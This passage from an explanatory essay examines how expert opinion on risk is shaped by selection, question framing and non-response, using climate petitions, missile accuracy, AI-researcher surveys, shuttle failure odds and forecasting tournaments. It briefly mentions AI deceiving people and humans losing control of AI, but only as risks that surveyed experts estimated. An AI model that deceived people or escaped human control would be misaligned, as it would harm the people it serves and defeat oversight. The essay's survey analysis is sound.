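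Some people may have signed the petition under a false impression. The mailing included a letter from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and a manuscript laid out almost exactly like an article in the academy's journal. In its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998), the academy's council wrote that the academy had nothing to do with the petition and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript.

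Even if all 31,487 signers had been climatologists, the petition would be hard to interpret, because it does not record how many people read it and declined to sign. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, calculated that the signers were about 0.3% of the 10.6 million Americans with suitable degrees. Most of the other 99.7% had presumably never seen the petition, so the lack of their signatures does not show that they disagreed with it. Doran and Zimmerman, by contrast, knew how many people they had asked. Their survey and the petition also don't directly contradict each other, because someone could believe that humans are significantly warming the planet and still sign the petition if they expected the warming to be mild or disliked the treaty.

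### Who chooses to study a danger, and who chooses to build it

People choose their fields partly because of what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 science students have read the same few articles about a new technology, and 100 of them think it is very dangerous. Thirty of these worried students and nine of the others go on to study its risks. Ten worried students and 360 of the others get jobs building it. Now 77% of the risk researchers think the technology is very dangerous, compared with 3% of the builders, although nobody has learned anything new.

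The gap may widen later, because researchers who decide that the danger is small have a reason to change subjects, and engineers who come to fear the technology have a reason to quit. Builders may also profit if people think their product is safe. Risk researchers need funding, and Goldman suggests that a research community competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence, especially to outsiders. Selection can bias surveys of AI researchers in both directions, since some respondents build AI systems and others chose to study the dangers of those systems.

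Values can have a similar effect. *Expert Disagreement* reports that in 2017, American experts who thought a Republican health insurance bill would save taxpayers a lot of money tended to think that few poor people would lose coverage, while those who expected many to lose it tended to think the savings were exaggerated. A big reform could easily save a lot of money and leave many people uninsured, but few experts seemed to believe this.

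None of this shows which group is right. The 100 worried students may have read the articles most carefully. But a headcount of either group partly measures who joined it. People's views are more informative when they disagree with most of their own group, as when a builder warns of a danger or a risk researcher calls one overrated. Views are also more informative when people came to the subject for reasons other than their opinion of the risk. Charney, whose panel estimated climate sensitivity in 1979, was already known for his work on weather forecasting. Surveys could ask risk researchers what they believed before they entered the field, because selection is less likely to explain the views of those who have since changed their minds.

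### Why the people closest to a technology may be less certain

People who build a technology may have an interest in playing down its dangers, but they also know a great deal about what can go wrong. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how the United States developed accurate nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He found that people who helped produce knowledge about the missiles were often less certain of it than people who only relied on it.

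An engineer who worked on a guidance system would know how many assumptions lay behind an official accuracy figure. An officer or official who was committed to the missiles but saw only the figure could be more confident in it. The strongest doubts came from people who favoured other weapons. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, wanted the United States to keep relying on bombers and questioned whether its missiles would work. Uncertainty therefore falls and then rises with distance from the work, a pattern MacKenzie called the "certainty trough".

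Outside critics of the missiles had a motive to doubt them, but they also pointed out that the United States usually tested its land-based missiles by firing them from California towards the Pacific, whereas in a war they would have flown over the Arctic.

MacKenzie's finding and the surveys of earth scientists, in which the people closest to the subject agreed most, can both be true, because a climate scientist can be sure that humans are warming the planet and very unsure how much warmer it will get. MacKenzie based the pattern on interviews and documents about one secretive technology, not on a poll that measured each group's confidence, so it may not hold everywhere. It is still a good reason to be careful with confident people who use experts' figures but did not produce them. For example, a minister who quotes an epidemic model may not know what it leaves out, while the modeller probably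 does.

### When outsiders are right

Outsiders do sometimes correct a field. Radar engineers found that physicists had the speed of light wrong, and scientists who study airborne particles were right about COVID-19 when the World Health Organization was not. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a fair question. In early 2020, infection-control specialists could have accused the physicist Lidia Morawska of trespassing, because the spread of disease was their subject. But how long a particle floats in the air is a question of physics, so the specialists were trespassing on her subject. Ballantyne's definition supports Morawska because it depends on evidence and skill, not job titles.

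Ballantyne believes he can dismiss astrologers' claims without their skills because he has good reason to think their methods don't work. *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people who already thought religion or critical theory was nonsense could dismiss it in the same way. Track records partly answer this objection, since anyone can check whether horoscopes come true. An outsider who can't point to similar failures should be slower to write off a whole field.

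Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think an outsider also needs to be good at judging whom to defer to and how, which involves taking the specialists' opinions and debates very seriously. Aslakson, the radar surveyor, did something like this when he looked for faults in his own work before he questioned the accepted speed of light.

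Ballantyne suggests that experts who have to trespass on another field should work with a colleague from that field, who can tell them whether their answer makes sense. Morawska wrote her appeal with Donald Milton, who had trained as a doctor. By contrast, when researchers who knew more about medicine than Pauling tested high doses of vitamin C and did not find the benefits he had claimed, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

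A layperson who can't judge an outsider's argument can still watch whether specialists are starting to accept it. *Expert Disagreement* recommends looking at which positions gain support as younger and more recently trained people enter a field. American readers who followed this advice would have rejected continental drift in 1930 and started to take it seriously in the mid-1960s, decades late but a few years before most geologists accepted it.

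## How much do survey answers depend on who is asked and how?

A researcher who has decided whom to count as an expert still has to word the questions, find those people and persuade them to answer. Surveys about artificial intelligence help show how much these choices matter, because several teams have asked about the same subject in different ways. The typical respondent in one survey gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In another, 3% of respondents named such a disaster as their greatest worry about AI. In a third, the typical estimate for a similar disaster was 25%.

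### One survey, several answers

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the best known of these surveys in October 2023. It invited everyone it could find an address for who had published the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 people took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that these researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

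An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap therefore looks like a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or format of what is in substance the same question. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups probably had much the same opinions to begin with. But the questions differed by more than a word, because people asked about occupations had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about why a machine could not do a particular job, such as a midwife's, may well lead someone to give a later date.

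The question about tasks also came in two formats. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues had found the same pattern in their earlier surveys. The published date of 2047 combines answers from both formats.

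In the previous survey, in the summer of 2022, the blended date was 2060. It moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about 14 months, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. This shift is smaller than the gap between the two formats, but it is easier to believe because AI Impacts used the same formats both times, and a constant bias in the formats wouldn't produce a shift. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but in 2023 respondents from those two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider pool doesn't explain the change. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 its website still listed the results as "coming soon".

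Respondents also estimated the chance of disaster in two ways. For one question, they had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. Each person also got one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% for both the plain version and one limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for one in which the cause was humans' inability to control AI.

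The 10% median is odd, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Terrorists might use it to design a virus, for example. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. But the two groups' answers differed less than their medians did. Of the people who got the plain version, 47% answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who got the version about control, and chance could explain that difference. Most people choose round numbers, so a few different answers can double the median.

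### Percentages and "1 in X"

All four questions asked for a percentage, which may be a poor format for tiny risks. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. Some first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who were asked in a more usual format. A factor of a million is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

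Someone with only a vague feeling that extinction is very unlikely might type 5% because it looks like a small number, while someone who has just read about lightning might decide that a sensible answer should be much smaller. Both formats influence answers, and the study changed the examples and the form of the answer together, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that this problem affects the researchers' median much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that people who meant one in a million but felt they should enter a whole number would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also answered 10% or more, and she thinks it would be strange if they meant what they typed while the people who typed 5 did not. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that nobody has shown the "1 in X" answers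 to be more accurate.

These are good replies to the idea that respondents mistyped a number they had in mind, but they are weaker against the possibility that many respondents had no number in mind and let the format suggest one. Grace also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about AI's effects on society, and had presumably come across other rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. But people who already find a danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. AI researchers are used to working with probabilities and may be less suggestible than the graduates. Randomly assigning them to the two formats would be an inexpensive way to find out.

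### Five surveys

Four later surveys differed in both their questions and their respondents. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues describe a poll that their team at University College London (UCL) held in the summer of 2024. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk in a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's answers and may revise their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates of catastrophic risk from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of more than 300 experts who have made regular forecasts since 2025 alongside 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The fourth survey was held before the 2026 Summit on Existential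 Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, and 59 attendees agreed to make their answers public.

| Who and when | Question | Horizon | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: 2,778 authors at six AI venues, October 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | None, or 100 years | 15% | Median 5% (10% if the cause is loss of control) |
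| O’Donovan and colleagues: 4,260 authors of AI preprints, June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | None | 7.6% or 4%, depending on the count | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Saeri and colleagues: 272 experts on AI risk, September–November 2025 | Chance that each of 24 risks causes catastrophic harm, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Five years | 20% of the 826 invitations the team could track | Mean of 10% or more for 18 risks; highest 21.5% |
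| Forecasting Research Institute: LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Chance that AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within a five-year period, given slow or rapid progress | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Not stated | Median by 2100: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment | 2100 | Not stated | Median 25% |

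No two rows ask for the same thing, so the numbers in the last column can all be accurate reports of what people think.

### What the questions asked for

The UCL figure of 3.4% is the share of respondents who named extinction, while the AI Impacts figure of 5% is the median probability that respondents gave it. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about a current problem, such as fraud. If every AI researcher thought this way, the UCL figure would be 0% and the AI Impacts figure would be 5%.

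A question that allows only one answer also makes every worry look rare. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories, and the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. Just 1.3% named harm to the environment, but the other respondents may worry about it too. The percentages also depend on how the categories are divided. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate from existential risk (3.4%), although some people who gave those answers presumably feared much the same disaster. Together, the four categories account for at most 10.4%.

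The two surveys got similar results where they asked about similar things. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any of the ten other scenarios. Disinformation was also one of the three harms that UCL's respondents ticked most often. Both groups were optimistic on the whole. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 87% of UCL's respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

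The Delphi results look far more alarming, because they cover only five years. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI's "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, would cause catastrophic harm by September 2030. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% risk of AI acquiring the means to build dangerous weapons, or doing damage on a scale "that could kill millions". But a loss of $100 billion also counted as catastrophic, so an expert who expected very expensive cyberattacks and no deaths could have given the same answer. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. The experts could also count severe enough harm to democracy or privacy as catastrophic.

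Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot because some risks on their list already seemed to cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that the different kinds of catastrophe may not be equally bad, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%. They warn against combining the 24 figures to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, since the risks overlap and one could set off another. Their figures are means, which can differ from medians. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9% and the median was 5%.

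In LEAP's forecasts, the same panel gave very different probabilities for events of different sizes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. For the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the medians were 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the number of deaths the Delphi study required. The medians for a catastrophe on this scale by 2030 were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, far below the Delphi figures for roughly the same period.

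These LEAP estimates are conditional on the pace of progress, so combining them into a single number requires a probability for each pace. Someone who thought rapid progress 30% likely and slow progress 70% likely, and accepted the panel's medians for 2100, would arrive at 4.4% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%). With rapid progress at 80% and slow progress at 20%, the result would be 8.4%. This calculation leaves out the panel's moderate-progress scenario.

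### When a share of the panel is not a probability

In 2025, the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" over slow or moderate progress as the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had not given a probability of rapid progress.

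A forecaster's probability for an outcome can be very different from the share of the panel she expects to vote for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to call it rapid anyway. Her best guess for the panel's vote is then 18% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%), nearly twice her own probability. Another forecaster might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 30% of the panel to call it rapid, so he should answer 30% when asked to predict the vote.

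The institute asked the roundabout question so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. After the criticism, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fully repair the result, because some experts probably made the same mistake when they answered. At least one panel member later admitted to misreading the question. Asking for both numbers separately would have avoided the confusion and still let the institute score the forecasts.

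### Who was on the list

A sampling frame is the list of people from which a survey's respondents are drawn. The AI Impacts frame consisted of people who had recently published at selective venues. UCL's frame was much broader. It included 165,226 people who had written papers posted on a preprint website, among them engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The Delphi team invited specialists in AI risk, asked them to suggest colleagues and let others nominate themselves. Each expert rated only the risks they felt they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than most.

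The summit survey is the clearest case of answers depending on who is asked. Its question was close to AI Impacts' 100-year question, but its median answer was 25%, compared with 5% for AI Impacts. The lowest answer from the 59 attendees was 5%. People seldom become leaders in preventing existential disasters unless they already think such disasters fairly likely, as the organisers acknowledged when they published the results. The 25% median is a good description of what prominent people in that field believe, but it is not the view of AI experts in general.

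Selection probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The attendees answered more than two years later, after fast progress in AI. Their question didn't mention AI, so their answers could include the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic, although most probably had AI chiefly in mind. They also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not make the future bad.

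Surveys of similar groups can still give different medians. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey of 524 authors from two of the same conferences, in which the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2%. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 all gave 5%. Opinion may have dipped in between, but a three-point difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

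LEAP's members come from several professions, but profession seems to have made surprisingly little difference to their forecasts. In the first three waves, which were mostly about AI's progress and uses, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Of 408 pairwise comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would have produced about 20. In the surveys of earth scientists, by contrast, economic geologists and climate specialists disagreed sharply about global warming. But economists who agree to make regular forecasts about AI may not be typical of economists, and some of the groups had only about 70 people, so the comparisons could easily have missed modest differences.

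### Who answered

The UCL team's paper gives its survey's response rate as 7.6%, while Grace's FAQ gives it as 4%. Both figures come from the same records but count different groups. The team emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed only the 4,260 finished surveys (about 4% of those invited) in which the respondent had ticked "yes" on a consent form.

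Of the people AI Impacts contacted at working email addresses, 15% answered at least one question and about 14% finished the survey. Its response rate was a good deal higher than UCL's on any comparable count, probably in part because it paid respondents $50 each and UCL paid nothing.

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not, so a low response rate does not in itself make a result wrong. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. If researchers with that opinion were twice as likely to respond as others, the share among everyone invited would be about 41%, and the median estimate would be below 5%.

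Some researchers declined to take part in surveys because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to say why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research, such as drawing attention away from present-day problems.

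AI Impacts tried to keep this effect small. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who began answering finished the survey, so few people can have quit at the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have put extremely bad outcomes below 5%, including them would have lowered the share at 5% or above from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. But that assumption is extreme, since some of them must have left because they were busy.

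Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were also underrepresented. This partly supports a claim by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation and told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people. But seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who had studied there tended to expect advanced AI sooner and to give higher estimates of the risk. This imbalance would therefore have made the survey's forecasts of advanced AI later and its risk estimates lower.

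Grace's best evidence that campaigners didn't produce the headline figure comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. At most, the subject had come up in conversation a few times. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, yet their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. The figure is less impressive as a forecast, though, because many of the respondents behind it said they had hardly considered the question.

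### Should a survey ask for these probabilities at all?

Dietterich also objected to the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them reflected an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not all AI researchers believe. The question about five long-run outcomes did require that assumption. The three questions about extinction did not, so a researcher who thought such machines impossible could answer zero, but the medians for those questions were no lower.

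Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Vague questions make answers hard to interpret. Grace admits it isn't clear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. But specifying a mechanism could inflate the estimates, since a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is.

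Mitchell complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Other critics pointed to its funding, some of which comes from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went on payments meant to reduce bias. Funders' views could still influence which surveys exist and what they ask. They are less likely to have changed the answers, which were similar across several versions of the question.

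O'Donovan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain their views are. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, most of which reported only the 5%, but it is less fair to the survey, which also found that 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and that 38% gave extremely bad ones at least a 10% chance.

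UCL's open question avoids suggesting an answer, but it doesn't measure how likely respondents think any outcome is. Because respondents named a variety of worries, O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. The survey didn't define that term, so they may have meant many different things by it, but it is hard to believe that they all meant something ordinary.

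Grace answers such critics by pointing out that people had often claimed nobody working in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, it would be a good reason for the public to relax, and it takes a survey to find out that it is false. She also argues that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology or speed it up, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

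She does not claim that the numbers are reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that need more thorough analysis. Dietterich doubts that most respondents did any careful analysis before answering, and wants funding for research that assesses each risk properly. They disagree about whether the survey was worth doing, but both want the risks studied more thoroughly.

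## How accurate have experts' risk estimates been?

Thousands of AI researchers have estimated the chance of disaster, but they have no track record of forecasting such disasters. Experts in some other subjects do have track records, which range from excellent to no better than a newspaper reader's.

### When experience makes people accurate

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition when they began work on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitive judgements went wrong, while Klein had studied, with some admiration, fire commanders who could tell when a house was about to collapse. They found that they agreed about most things. They argue that people develop skilled intuition if their environment has regular patterns that provide reliable clues to what will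 happen, and if they have enough opportunity to learn those clues. Learning them takes feedback, which Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say must be immediate and accurate.

Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before a blood test did, and when researchers questioned them about particular cases, they found that the nurses were using some signs not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders also get feedback every day, but they can't learn much from it, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it.

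Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease.

Weather forecasters work in nearly ideal conditions, since the atmosphere obeys known physics and they find out the next day whether it rained. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain were very well calibrated. When forecasters gave a 30% chance, it rained about 30% of the time. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are less successful with hail than with ordinary rain and temperature. They call being good at some parts of a job and not at others "fractionated expertise", and think it is the rule among professionals.

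Political experts have done much worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from nearly 300 of them over about two decades and published the results in 2005. Events that they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. The experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the subject rather than the experts, because they think large-scale history is too complicated to predict. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

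They call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible". That may be right for forecasts decades ahead, but it is too pessimistic for forecasts months ahead. In a tournament that US intelligence funded from 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues found the first "superforecasters", people who consistently did better than others on political and economic questions, mostly ones with answers due within a year. Nobody has yet shown that superforecasters have the same advantage when forecasting fifty years ahead.

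An expert's confidence does little to distinguish the two kinds of forecast. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate. People tend to be confident when their information is consistent, whether or not it is good.

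### The odds of losing a space shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates at NASA of the chance of such an accident ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at odds of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

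NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about one loss in every 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two shuttles would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Engineers who spoke to Feynman after the accident had an obvious reason to be pessimistic, but a range safety officer had reached a similar figure by counting past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The officer allowed for early mistakes that nobody would repeat and for NASA's special care, and thought that a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable. NASA officials replied, correctly, that those rockets had carried no crew. Carrying a crew gave NASA a reason to try harder, but it was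 not evidence that trying harder had made the shuttle a thousand times safer.

The engineers' figure was probably too low for the early flights. NASA's analysts later reviewed the whole programme and estimated that the first flights had about a 1 in 10 chance of ending in disaster, and the last ones about 1 in 90.

The managers had some feedback, since the shuttle had returned safely from all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. But 24 safe flights in a row are almost certain if the chance of disaster on each flight is 1 in 100,000, and still 79% likely if it is 1 in 100, so this record favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. Damage to the shuttle's parts was more informative. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several of those flights, and the same kind of seal failed on Challenger.

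### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament, co-organised by Tetlock, to compare specialists with superforecasters on much larger dangers. Its 169 participants, about half from each group, forecast the risks from artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

The participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then debated in online groups made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, and forecast again. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone debated and forecast once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, far longer than people usually spend on a survey, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive written arguments.

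The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so for questions about the distant future they asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those whose predictions came closest. They call this reciprocal scoring.

Rose Hadshar wrote up the results on AI with the institute. In the tournament, "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and a "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. About 30 participants counted as AI experts. Hadshar gives these medians:

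| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 was 200 times as high. For extinction from all causes by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results gives medians of 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The two groups' estimates were closest on nuclear war. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

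Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate did not materially change either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes's rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they don't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

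The format may partly explain why the debate failed to persuade participants, so that failure doesn't show they were unwilling to learn. In comments on the announcement, some participants said they had dropped in and out of slow comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous strangers. One had often waited more than a week for a reply and forgotten the argument by then. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but never in a discussion of this kind.

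Each group also had its own selection problem. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry more about AI.

Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the superforecasters, who were better at predicting other people's answers. In both groups, the best predictors also gave lower estimates of the risk. But the superforecasters' lead came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. That familiarity could help them predict each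 other's answers without making their risk estimates more accurate.

### What had happened by 2025

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that specialists forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the bottom 3% of tournament participants.

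All of them underestimated AI. The questions about it asked for scores on three tests, which covered competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). Another asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened were:

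| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four have the same cause, the unexpectedly rapid improvement of large language models, so they shouldn't count as separate failures. The participants also stopped forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

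By contrast, superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

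In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the specialists less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. People who work on or choose to study a technology may tend to be optimistic about how quickly it will improve, and for AI that optimism happened to be justified. In 2022, a reader could not have used the two groups' general forecasting records to tell which to believe on either subject.

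Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but no better than continuing the trend. These results reflect less badly on the forecasters than they seem to, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Always predicting no change works well on such questions, but it would never predict a pandemic.

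The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The institute had hoped that the most accurate short-run forecasters would share a view of the long-run danger. One reason they didn't may be that the people most worried about AI and those least worried had made similar forecasts about the next few years, so the outcomes couldn't show which group was right about the longer term.

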